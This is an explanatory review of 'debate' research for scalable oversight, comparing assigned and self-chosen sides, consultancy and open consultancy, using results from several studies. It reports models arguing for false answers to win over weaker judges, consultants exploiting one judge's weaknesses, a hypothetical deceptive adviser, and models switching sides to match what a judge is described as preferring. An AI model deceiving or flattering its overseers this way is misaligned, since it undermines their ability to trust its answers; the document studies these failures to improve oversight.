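1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₀ − *r*₁))).

For example, if one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 60%, the target is about 67%. If the scores are 90% and 10%, it is over 99%.

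Both speeches in a pair always defend the same answer. The model learns to argue better for an answer, but its training never compares arguing for the truth with arguing for a falsehood. In the 2018 game, a debater that lost with a bad answer could learn to open with a different one, but training on assigned sides doesn't teach a model which answer to choose.

During training, the debater's win rate against the other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge, which had never trained on these debaters' speeches, was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one trained only by imitation. This gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither the debater's reward nor the judge's training used the answer key, though Arnesen and colleagues relied on the dataset to ensure that one of the two answers was right.

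### Why an opponent helped

Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, rewarding them for persuading the judge with no opponent present. After training, the judge sided with the consultants in about 50% of cases, up from 36%, but was no more accurate. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the judge had become less accurate as consultants improved, perhaps partly because it agreed too readily. Arnesen and colleagues note that this judge sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. A judge that always agrees is right half the time when consultants are wrong half the time, so 54% accuracy is a weak baseline.

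Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy to separate the reasons debate does better. The accuracies are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | Speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
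| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers together, by consultants who can't see each other's | 75% |
| Debate | Speeches for both answers together, by debaters who can reply | 77% |

Hearing a case for each answer accounts for seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate. Replies can account for at most two points, although Irving and colleagues considered them central to debate. Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that replies affected the judge's decisions.

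The opponent seems to have mattered more during training. In a version with only one speech per side, a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge, because neither speaker can reply. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both formats. From the halfway point on, the judge was more accurate with every version of the model trained in debates than with any version trained in consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that a baseless claim is easier to notice beside a speech full of evidence, so a debater gains less by making one.

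Changes in the speeches fit this explanation. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story. The consultants quoted about 70% less, although that figure is noisy. In their second speeches, 98% of what they quoted repeated quotes from the first. The debaters' skills carried over almost perfectly to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which had not been trained as a judge. The consultants' skills carried over much less well, which suggests that they had partly learned the weaknesses of one judge.

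### The answer the model would have chosen

Before training their model to win debates, Arnesen and colleagues asked it which of the two answers to each question it would rather defend, and used its choices to sort the questions by difficulty. It picked the correct answer 66% of the time. This let them see what happened when a debater had to defend a correct answer that the model had not picked before training.

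| Answer the model would defend | Judge accuracy, single consultancy | Judge accuracy, debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 73.5% | 82.5% |
| Wrong | 56.7% | 65.7% |

If both copies had been free to choose, they would probably have agreed on a wrong answer for about a third of the questions, and the judge would have heard no case for the right one. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, one copy had to argue for the right answer to these questions, and the judge chose it about two-thirds of the time. Over all the questions, the judge was right 77% of the time without reading the story, compared with 66% for the model, which had read it.

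The comparison is slightly unfair because the model was trained to defend answers, not to choose them. A stronger model would also pick the wrong answer less often. But when a model does pick the wrong answer, assigning sides can bring out evidence it would otherwise have had no reason to present. Nobody needs to know in advance which answer is right, but the right answer must be one of the two assigned.

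## What practical reasons kept sides assigned?

Researchers kept assigning sides after 2018 mainly because it gave them more debates and made the verdicts easier to score. They stated some of their reasons, and others can be inferred from their experimental designs.

### Capable debaters mostly agree

If debaters choose their own answers and both pick the right one, the judge never hears an argument for a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues gave this reason for assigning sides to human players, and Michael and colleagues gave it for their trials. The problem grows as debaters improve.

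Suppose that two debaters each pick the right answer to 90% of two-option questions, and that their mistakes are independent. They disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens with probability

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Suppose two debaters choose their own answers to 1,000 questions. If both are right on 810 and both are wrong on 10, only the remaining 180 questions produce debates. If the experimenter assigns the sides, all 1,000 do.

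Two copies of one model will disagree even less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If each copy is right with probability *a* and the correlation between their mistakes is *ρ*, they disagree with probability

2*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *ρ*).

An accuracy of 90% is realistic. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater on nine sets of questions. The answer the model chose was right on 88% of questions about an article hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with no article, and 71% of questions with images. The table shows how many debates 1,000 questions would produce at these rates.

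| Each debater's accuracy | Independent mistakes | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 180 | 90 |
| 88% | 211 | 106 |
| 84% | 269 | 134 |
| 71% | 412 | 206 |

Such losses matter most when people judge the debates. Khan and colleagues had only 200 usable questions for their human judges, who could see each story only once. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could read the story. Two independent debaters with that accuracy would have disagreed on about 28 of the 200 questions.

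Bowman gave a different reason when an audience member asked why debate makes one side argue for something it doesn't believe, since peer review works without this. He said people can usually assume that a colleague believes the claim they argue for, but researchers shouldn't assume this about language models. A model may not pick the side that its evidence best supports. He compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. This reason would still apply outside experiments, on questions with no answer key.

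Critics of adversarial trials object that the more skilled or better-funded side has an advantage. Michael and colleagues reply that using two copies of one model could remove this imbalance. The main alternative in law is a neutral magistrate who investigates the case, but an AI magistrate would already have to be truth-seeking, and researchers are studying debate because they don't know how to ensure that.

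### The judge always has a right answer to find

Assigning sides ensures that one of the judge's two options is correct. If both debaters chose the same wrong answer, even a perfect judge would have no right answer to pick. An experimenter needs an answer key to score the judge whether or not the debaters choose their answers, but if the debaters wrote their own, someone would also have to grade those answers first.

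Michael and colleagues state this reason directly. They also used the answer key to coach participants, who saw the correct answer after every debate.

### Exactly one answer is right

With two fixed answers, a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Michael and colleagues wanted this 50% baseline for consultancy as well as debate, and in 91% of sessions their judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%. But Radhakrishnan's blind judge, who saw no arguments, did much better than 50%, so experimenters still have to measure how well a judge does alone.

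Reducing QuALITY's four options to two may also have affected the results. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* calls the effect unclear, because four arguments would have shown the judge more of the story. Radhakrishnan's best guess was that judges would be less accurate with four options but improve more over some baselines.

Fixed answers also keep the debaters' answers from overlapping, although this reason is mostly implicit in the designs. If one debater answered the vacation question with "Bali" and the other with "a warm island", both could be right, and the verdict would be little evidence of whether the judge can find the truth. Khan and colleagues addressed a similar problem by removing questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense once two of the other options are gone.

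### Swapping sides separates truth from skill

Assigning sides lets researchers swap them. Khan and colleagues did this because some answers are easier to defend than others. Suppose that model X beats model Y 80% of the time when X has the right answer and 40% of the time when X has the wrong one. Across an equal number of debates on each side, X wins 60%, which measures its skill relative to Y. The right answer wins 80% of the debates in which X defends it and 60% of those in which Y does, so it wins 70% overall.

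If the models chose their own answers, the better debater might also be better at picking the right answer. Its win rate would then reflect both abilities, and the experimenter couldn't tell how much came from each.

Khan and colleagues used the swap to give every debater separate skill ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues did the same with five debaters and a wider range of questions. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer. Khan and colleagues had found that this advantage grew with persuasiveness, but in the study by Kenton and colleagues it grew only slightly on questions about a hidden article and showed no clear trend on text questions without one.

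Speaking order can also distort the result. Michael and colleagues had both debaters give their opening statements simultaneously so that neither could frame the debate by speaking first, and a dishonest debater couldn't speak second and build a story around the honest one's opening. Kenton and colleagues compared simultaneous turns with alternating ones and found no significant difference in judge accuracy.

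### Datasets already contain wrong answers

Multiple-choice tests come with wrong answers that somebody has already written and often checked. These answers seem to have encouraged researchers to assign sides. This is an inference from their designs, although Bowman did remark that one can "trivially" cut two of QuALITY's four choices to fit the format. Kenton and colleagues kept the right answer and one random wrong answer from each multiple-choice question, which let them run experiments totaling about five million calls to language models.

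GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, needs more work because it gives only the right answers. For *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write the wrong ones. For each problem, the model listed possible mistakes, drafted at least three wrong solutions, assessed how plausible they were and refined the best.

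Under the prompt, the wrong solution should contain a conceptual mistake, such as reading "4 more than last time" as "last time was 4 more", because debaters with calculators would rarely add incorrectly. Its style should also not differ from the correct one's in ways that would let the judge spot it without understanding the maths. A debater that wrote its own false answer would have to meet both requirements itself.

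### The reward is simple

When debaters are assigned opposing answers, a single number from the judge is enough to set both debaters' rewards, as in Radhakrishnan's formula. The 2018 game also has a winner and a loser, so free choice doesn't rule out this kind of reward. But when both debaters defend the same answer, the judge's confidence in it can't show who argued better, so the judge has to compare their arguments. Radhakrishnan doesn't say he assigned sides because of the reward, so this reason is also an inference.

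Khan and colleagues add that copies of a model trained to convince a judge should receive identical prompts. With assigned sides, the experimenter needs to change only the answer named in the prompt.

Michael and colleagues assigned sides in their experiment, but in their plans for training AI debaters, the debater generates its own answer and then tries to convince the judge of it.

### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

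Judge accuracy can be misleading when the model chooses its answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is the judge. But the judge would believe a lie just as readily, so training with this judge would not reward honesty over lying.

They therefore measure how much more a system earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenter runs each question twice, once with the system assigned the true answer and once with it assigned the false one. Let *p*_T be the judge's final probability for the true answer in the first run, and *p*_F the judge's final probability for the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

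log *p*_T − log *p*_F.

If *p*_T is 0.8 and *p*_F is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to one. They do when copies of the same model debate each other and speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy counts as the system under test. The difference is then the log-odds of the right answer, which is also the reward Radhakrishnan's formula gives the argument for that answer.

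The next table compares three imaginary judges. The third column gives each judge's average confidence in the right answer when a system that is right 90% of the time picks its own side. The fourth column gives the same average when the experimenter assigns each side equally often.

| *p*_T | *p*_F | System chooses | Experimenter assigns | Score difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | 50% | 0 |
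| 0.8 | 0.6 | 76% | 60% | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% | 70% | 0.85 |

A judge who believes everything gives the system no reason to tell the truth, but looks best when the system chooses its answer. The experimenter can correct this by assigning sides evenly, which makes that judge look worst.

In assigned-side experiments, judge accuracy is more informative about incentives than Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues allow. They call the earlier comparisons between debate and consultancy incorrect because those comparisons relied on accuracy. But if sides are assigned evenly and the only reward is for winning, the truth's win rate minus the falsehood's always equals 2 × accuracy − 1. In Michael and colleagues' human trials, accuracy was 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. Debate therefore still gave the stronger incentive to tell the truth, which raised a debater's chance of winning by 68 percentage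 points and a consultant's by 48.

The logarithmic version can give a different ranking because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. If *p*_T is 0.3 and *p*_F is 0.1, the judge's average confidence in the right answer is 60%, the same as in the table's second row, but the score difference is 1.10 instead of that row's 0.29.

### How the formats compared

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested their measure on 100 GSM8K problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The debaters and advisers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge never had a calculator.

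They compared debate and consultancy with two simpler formats. In one, the judge answers alone, and a system scores well if its answer matches what the judge already believes. In the other, which they call propaganda, the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. Propaganda stands in for ordinary training on human feedback.

These results use the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, instead of the logarithm. On this scale, the difference between the rewards for truth and falsehood can be at most 2, and zero means the rewards are equal.

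| Format | Score difference |
| --- | --- |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate did best, but its lead over the judge alone was modest. A difference of 1.24 corresponds to an average confidence of about 81% in the right answer, and simultaneous debate raised this to about 85%. Neither extra turns nor switching from alternating to simultaneous speeches made a significant difference, though Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect the problems were too simple to need long debates. They describe the experiment as small and call for more questions and more judge models.

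Kenton and colleagues also found that debate beat consultancy on all their tasks when they assigned the sides. But on text questions with no hidden article, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. They consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time.

The very low figures for consultancy are harder to interpret. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, but differences in the prompts may also explain some of the gap between consultancy and propaganda. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The prompt for debate and propaganda instead asked for the best possible case, including a plausible interpretation of the question that would make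 the assigned answer right.

### What assigned sides cannot measure

An experiment that assigns every answer can't show which answer a debater would have given. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues try to predict this from the score difference, *d*. They suppose that a system argues for the truth with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*β*)),

where *β* sets how weakly it responds to the reward. If *β* is close to zero, the system always takes the side that pays more. If *β* is very large, it chooses at random. With *β* = 1, a difference of 1.4 predicts that it will choose the truth about 80% of the time, and a difference of 0.3 predicts about 57%.

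These are predictions about a system that optimizes only its score, and *β* is an assumption. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of GSM8K problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time. That rate reflects the model's earlier training as well as its mathematical ability, and training it to win debates could change its choices. The score difference also depends on how well a model told to defend a false answer imitates one that would choose to defend it.

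Assignment also changes which questions the lies are about. Kenton and colleagues point out that an experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike, whereas a model choosing for itself probably makes most of its mistakes on hard questions. Judges may catch assigned lies about easy questions and still miss the mistakes the model would make on its own. An average score difference can hide such cases. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst differences, because a single rare failure could be catastrophic.

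Assigned debates also don't show how often a user would need a debate. Suppose a user accepts any answer on which two debaters who choose their own answers agree, and holds a debate only when they differ. If each debater is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on the right answer to 81% of questions and disagree on 18%. If the judge is right in 76% of the debates, as Khan and colleagues' model judge was with assigned sides, the user gets the right answer about 95% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because the questions the debaters disagree on are likely to be harder than average.

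When the debaters' mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to about 92%, and the user accepts a shared wrong answer on 55 of every 1,000 questions. If the debaters make exactly the same mistakes, they never debate, and the user accepts all 100 wrong answers.

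## What happened when models were allowed to choose their answer again?

When researchers let models defend the answers they would have given anyway, a single adviser looked much better compared with debate. An adviser that chooses its own side is usually right, so a judge can do well by believing it. Judges still caught more of the model's mistakes when an opponent argued against it. A later study measured debaters' beliefs beforehand and found that they won more often when arguing for what they believed, which makes the results of experiments with assigned sides harder to interpret.

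### Roger's objection

In most consultancy experiments, the experimenter makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. Fabien Roger objected to this in *Open consultancy* in March 2024. He proposed letting the adviser choose its side, and argued that researchers should check that debate improves on this simpler method.

Assigning the wrong answer half the time can make an adviser look much less useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a judge accepts the adviser's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the adviser is right with probability *h*, the judge is right with probability

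0.8*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*).

| Who picks the side | Adviser is right | Judge is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenter, evenly | 50% | 50% |
| Adviser | 90% | 74% |

The judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones in either case, so the whole 24-point difference comes from the adviser. This judge would do even better by accepting everything, which would make it right 90% of the time.

Letting the adviser choose its answer doesn't always raise judges' accuracy. When GPT-4 was the consultant in the trials by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 74% of the time when it defended the right answer and 87% when it defended the wrong one, because it lied clumsily. If GPT-4 had picked the right answer 90% of the time and judges had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have fallen from about 80% to 75%.

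One of the researchers behind the even split defended it in the comments on Roger's post, arguing that a judge could score 90% without supervising anything, by deferring completely to an adviser known to be 90% accurate. That would make it harder to see how much each format helps. The researcher added that nobody intended to use this form of consultancy to answer real questions. Roger accepted the even split as a way to study what makes debate work, but not as the baseline that debate has to beat for getting answers from an untrusted expert.

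### What Roger expected training to do

Roger's method is a way to train an adviser as well as to question one.

1. The adviser picks one of two answers.
2. It writes a justification.
3. A non-expert judge reads both and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. This estimate is the adviser's reward.
4. After training, the user takes whatever answer the adviser picks as final, without asking the judge.

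Roger had in mind an adviser that might be trying to deceive its users. Let *c*_T be the judge's estimate after the best possible case for the true answer, and *c*_F the estimate after the best possible case for the false one. An adviser that knows both numbers and wants the highest reward picks the true answer whenever *c*_T is larger than *c*_F, whatever its other aims are. If the two are equal, a hostile adviser can pick the false answer every time without losing any reward, whereas with a randomly assigned side the user would still be right half the time. Roger replies that a user who knew the two were equal for a question should flip a coin instead of consulting an AI.

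Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate when the judge is erratic. Suppose that arguments for the truth are slightly more convincing on average, but that random noise in the judge's ratings is much larger than the difference. In a debate, the answer with the higher rating wins. If the average difference is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the true answer wins only about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, the adviser has to choose an answer before the judge rates its argument, so its best choice is always the true answer, which gets higher ratings on average. Roger calls some of the example's assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the opposing argument appears next to it.

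Choosing a side late can also help the adviser reason honestly. Suppose the truth of a mathematical claim depends on a long calculation whose result nobody can guess. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will contradict the answer it must defend. An adviser that hasn't chosen a side can do the calculation openly and then pick the answer it supports.

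Khan, whose team had run the GPT-4-Turbo debates, disputed the idea that truth is more convincing when the judge hears only one side. He said he could write plausible arguments both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept it. In a debate, the judge would see both and could accept only one. Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for work on AIs that might be scheming, but not for cases where the judge lacks the expertise to follow the subject. Roger agreed that debate would probably do better with very smart AIs, but said only experiments could show on which tasks this starts to matter. He gave a 70% chance that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY.

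### Restoring part of the choice

Kenton and colleagues compared assigned and open versions of both formats on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the judge couldn't see an article that the debaters could read. Five used text questions on subjects such as maths, logic and science, with nothing hidden from the judge, and one combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 did all the arguing. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and the small open-weight model Gemma 7B.

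Kenton and colleagues built the open versions from existing arguments. They asked Gemini each question directly to find out which answer it would choose. They had already run every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so for open consultancy they kept only the runs in which Gemini had defended the answer it chose. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and labelled the debater defending Gemini's chosen answer the protagonist.

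This brings back only part of the choice debaters had in the 2018 game. The answers still come from a dataset, and the opponent must disagree even when the protagonist is right, so the two can never both tell the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest a future version in which both debaters choose freely and may choose the same answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a 2026 paper, lets both debaters argue for their own positions and uses open consultancy as its main baseline. Gemini also picked its answers without being told it would have to convince anyone, so they show its best guess at the right answer, but not what it would defend if it had learned to win.

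Open debate uses the same transcripts as assigned debate, so the judge's overall accuracy is essentially the same. The new label only allows researchers to separate debates in which Gemini's own answer was right from those in which it was wrong.

### Right choices and wrong choices

In open consultancy, judges usually believed Gemini, and were about equally likely to do so whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, much like the judge in the 80% example. They were therefore very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. By contrast, human judges in Michael and colleagues' trials accepted right answers from human consultants more than twice as often as wrong ones.

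Judges were slightly less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy when Gemini had chosen the correct answer, but much more accurate when it had chosen an incorrect one. In open debate, they were still better at recognising correct choices than incorrect ones.

Whether debate or consultancy is more accurate overall depends on how often the model chooses correctly. If the model chooses correctly with probability *h*, then for every point of accuracy debate loses on right choices, debate must gain *h*/(1 − *h*) points on wrong choices to match consultancy's overall accuracy.

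| Type of question | Gemini chose correctly | Gain needed per point lost | More accurate overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden article | 88% | 7.3 points | Open consultancy |
| Text, nothing hidden | 84% | 5.3 points | About equal with the strongest judge, open consultancy with weaker ones |
| Text and images | 71% | 2.4 points | About equal |

As models improve and choose the correct answer more often, debate has to raise judge accuracy much more on the questions they get wrong to make up for each point it loses on the questions they get right. If a model chose correctly 95% of the time, debate would have to gain 19 points for every point lost. A judge can therefore be more accurate overall with an open consultant than with debate, even if the judge believes nearly all of the consultant's mistakes.

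For training, the cases where the model chose a wrong answer matter more than the overall figure. If a judge is as likely to believe a wrong answer as a right one, the model has no reason to abandon a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training with consultancy risks amplifying a model's existing mistakes, and that open debate is less likely to do so. This is a prediction, because they didn't train any models.

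Judges were also less accurate in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy when the consultant argued for a wrong answer, but about as accurate when it argued for the right one. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because Gemini's own mistakes are mostly on hard questions, while assigned wrong answers also cover easy ones. For example, a judge might catch 80% of wrong answers on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. If half the questions are hard, the judge catches 55% of assigned wrong answers. If Gemini chooses wrongly only on hard questions, the judge catches 30% of its wrong answers, even though the judge is as accurate as before on each kind of question.

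Gemini might also argue better for a wrong answer when it believes that answer. The filtered transcripts can't separate this explanation from question difficulty, because the questions Gemini found hard enough to get wrong are the same ones on which it preferred the wrong answer.

### Debate compared with answering alone

Even if debate beats consultancy, open or assigned, it may not be worth using, because a judge might do just as well without any advice. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than unaided, but all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

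On text questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the middle two rows because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so the judge was no less able than the debaters. The difference was not significant on the questions with images either.

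When debate failed, the judge was sometimes at fault. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. They also read 12 misjudged debates from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen an interpretation that suited its answer.

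Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training prepared them to answer questions but not to weigh debates, and that some training in judging would help. More recent AI judges have also had trouble using arguments well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one comparison in which the judges' accuracy fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy and from 85% to 79% after debate, though the drop after debate wasn't statistically significant.

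### Measuring what debaters believe

A model assigned to argue for a wrong answer isn't necessarily lying, because it may believe that answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what models believed before asking them to debate.

The researchers collected 300 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist who realises that the military will probably use their creation for mass destruction must decide whether to keep working on it. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

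Carro and colleagues put each question to each model five times, requiring a clear position, and recorded its most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145. Passing this test shows that an answer is stable, which is weaker than showing that the model believes it as a person would. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is relatively weak and that researchers haven't agreed on a better one.

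### Choosing a side to please the judge

Each model was then told that its goal was to convince a judge, and chose which side to defend. In one condition, the prompt also described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's belief. For instance, if a model put professional duty above revenge, the prompt might describe a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

When given this description, all four models often abandoned their own position for the one the judge seemed likely to prefer, but they rarely did so without it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected to be the only adviser, while the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent.

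Kovařík and Carey's model of the 2018 game would predict this. A debater that wants to win picks the answer it expects the judge to believe at the end, which is easy to guess when the judge has strong opinions. None of these models had been trained to win debates, but one line about the judge was enough to make the answers they chose differ from the answers they believed. Kenton and colleagues' open formats couldn't detect this behaviour because they treated Gemini's answer to a plain question as its choice.

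The experiment doesn't show whether switching sides would have helped debaters win. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates with instructions to be objective, and didn't play the person described to the debaters. In the debates where one model chose its side, that model also spoke first, and Haiku strongly favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing. Comparing debaters who chose with those who didn't would therefore mix the effect of choosing with the effect of speaking order.

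### Persuasive arguments and good arguments

In a separate set of debates, the two models wrote their arguments simultaneously, and each defended both sides of every question. All four models had higher Elo ratings when arguing for what they believed than when arguing against it. Consultants also persuaded the judge more often when they defended their own beliefs, whether or not they had chosen that side.

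Carro and colleagues also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5-chat, to compare individual arguments without telling it what their writer believed. It preferred arguments that went against the writer's beliefs, rating them as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The models had still won more often when they argued for their own beliefs.

Carro and colleagues suggest an analogy with human lying, which takes more mental effort and can produce longer, more elaborate stories, but they are unsure whether it applies to AI systems. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the models. In simultaneous debates, the judge reached the same verdict on a question about 85% of the time on average, regardless of which models were arguing or which side each had. Some of the dilemmas also had an obvious answer, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications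 they don't have. If the debaters and the judge all start with the same view, the side the debaters believe will tend to win even when the arguments for it are worse.

Having each model defend both sides makes the comparison between two models fair, because each gets the easier side once, but it doesn't remove this problem. If both models believe the easier side, every win for that side counts as a win for arguing in line with one's beliefs. The higher ratings therefore aren't clear evidence that believing something makes a model argue for it better.

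### Are two copies equally able?

If belief does affect persuasion, two copies of a model on opposite sides are less evenly matched than they seem. They have the same abilities, but one has to argue against the answer it believes. In experiments with an answer key, that copy is usually the one defending the wrong answer, because a capable model usually believes the right one.

Some of the truth's measured advantage would then be an advantage for whichever answer the model believes. This affects predictions of what debaters would do if they could choose. Experiments with assigned sides estimate *p*, the truth's win rate in the payoff table for the 2018 game, mostly from debates in which a model defends a falsehood it doesn't believe. A model that chooses its own side would believe many of the wrong answers it defended, at least before training taught it to defend whatever wins. Judges might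 catch fewer of those errors than the measured *p* suggests.

Assigning sides can also distort comparisons between models. In Carro and colleagues' debates with alternating turns, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had nearly identical ratings when they argued for their own beliefs. Claude's overall rating was much lower because it did worse when it had to argue against its beliefs. An experimenter who assigned sides and looked only at the overall ratings would call o3 the much stronger debater, even though much of the difference came from how well each model argued for things it didn't believe.

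Carro and colleagues think their results support the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The support is limited because their questions have no agreed answers, so they couldn't measure judge accuracy. A model that argues better for its beliefs misleads the judge when those beliefs are false. To separate the effect of belief from the effect of truth, an experimenter would need to find questions with known answers on which two equally skilled models disagree, then have each model defend both answers.

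## How do training experiments work when a debater writes its own answer?

In most of these experiments, one debater writes an answer and the other criticises it. A judge then decides whether the answer is right, and training rewards the first debater for convincing the judge. The first debater can therefore choose which answer to defend, as it could in the 2018 game. The second usually has a fixed side, because it is rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer.

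### Why training needs a written answer

Training on assigned sides, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, can teach a model to argue better for an answer but not to find a better one. For a system that writes programs or proofs, only the answer matters. A team at Google DeepMind plans to keep the first answer in a debate and discard everything after it, much as Irving and colleagues suggested. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the team's experiments, that the later turns serve only to make the training reward more accurate.

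### Proposer-critic debate

The usual format is proposer-critic debate, which has four steps.

1. The proposer reads a question and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads both and writes an assessment of the solution.
3. In longer versions, the proposer replies, and the critic may reply again.
4. The judge reads everything and decides whether the solution is right.

In the vacation example, Alice could still answer Alaska, but Bob would have no answer of his own to defend, though he could mention Bali as a reason to reject Alaska. The 2018 example about counting primes already worked this way.

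Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that they first tried having both debaters write solutions but soon abandoned this setup. If the judge scored each debater only on the quality of its final answer, neither had a reason to engage with the other. Two copies of the same model would also often write nearly the same solution.

The table compares the formats on the three decisions that the 2018 game left to the debaters.

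| Format | Who writes the candidate answers | Who decides what each debater defends | May both defend the same answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 game | Both debaters | Each debater | Yes |
| Assigned sides | Usually a dataset | The experimenter | No |
| Proposer-critic, critic may agree | The proposer | Each debater | Yes |
| Proposer-critic, critic must object | The proposer | The proposer for itself, the experimenter for the critic | No |

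A critic that must object has an assigned side, but the experimenter doesn't need an answer key to assign it, because the critic is told to attack whatever the proposer wrote. This avoids one of the two problems that Irving and colleagues saw in forcing a debater to lie, that somebody must first know which answers are false. The other problem remains, because the critic practices arguing against the truth whenever the proposer is right.

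### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues let the critic decide, after reading the solution and reasoning about it, whether to support or oppose it for the rest of the debate. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, the opponent always had to disagree, but Kenton suggested dropping that requirement to make the comparison with open consultancy fairer.

These experiments test whether a judge's verdicts would be accurate rewards for training, but they don't train any models. In each pairing, a stronger model plays both debaters and a weaker one from the same company judges them. The tasks are programming problems, grid puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-2 and, since an update in June 2026, olympiad-style maths. In open consultancy, the comparison condition, the model writes a solution and then defends it without a critic.

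Elasky and colleagues measure the judge by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who agrees with everything. For right answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for right answers and a second F1 calculated in the same way for wrong answers. Suppose a proposer is right 60% of the time and the judge accepts every answer. The judge's accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375, because its F1 is 0.75 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

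| Task | Debater and judge | Debate | Open consultancy | Solution only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
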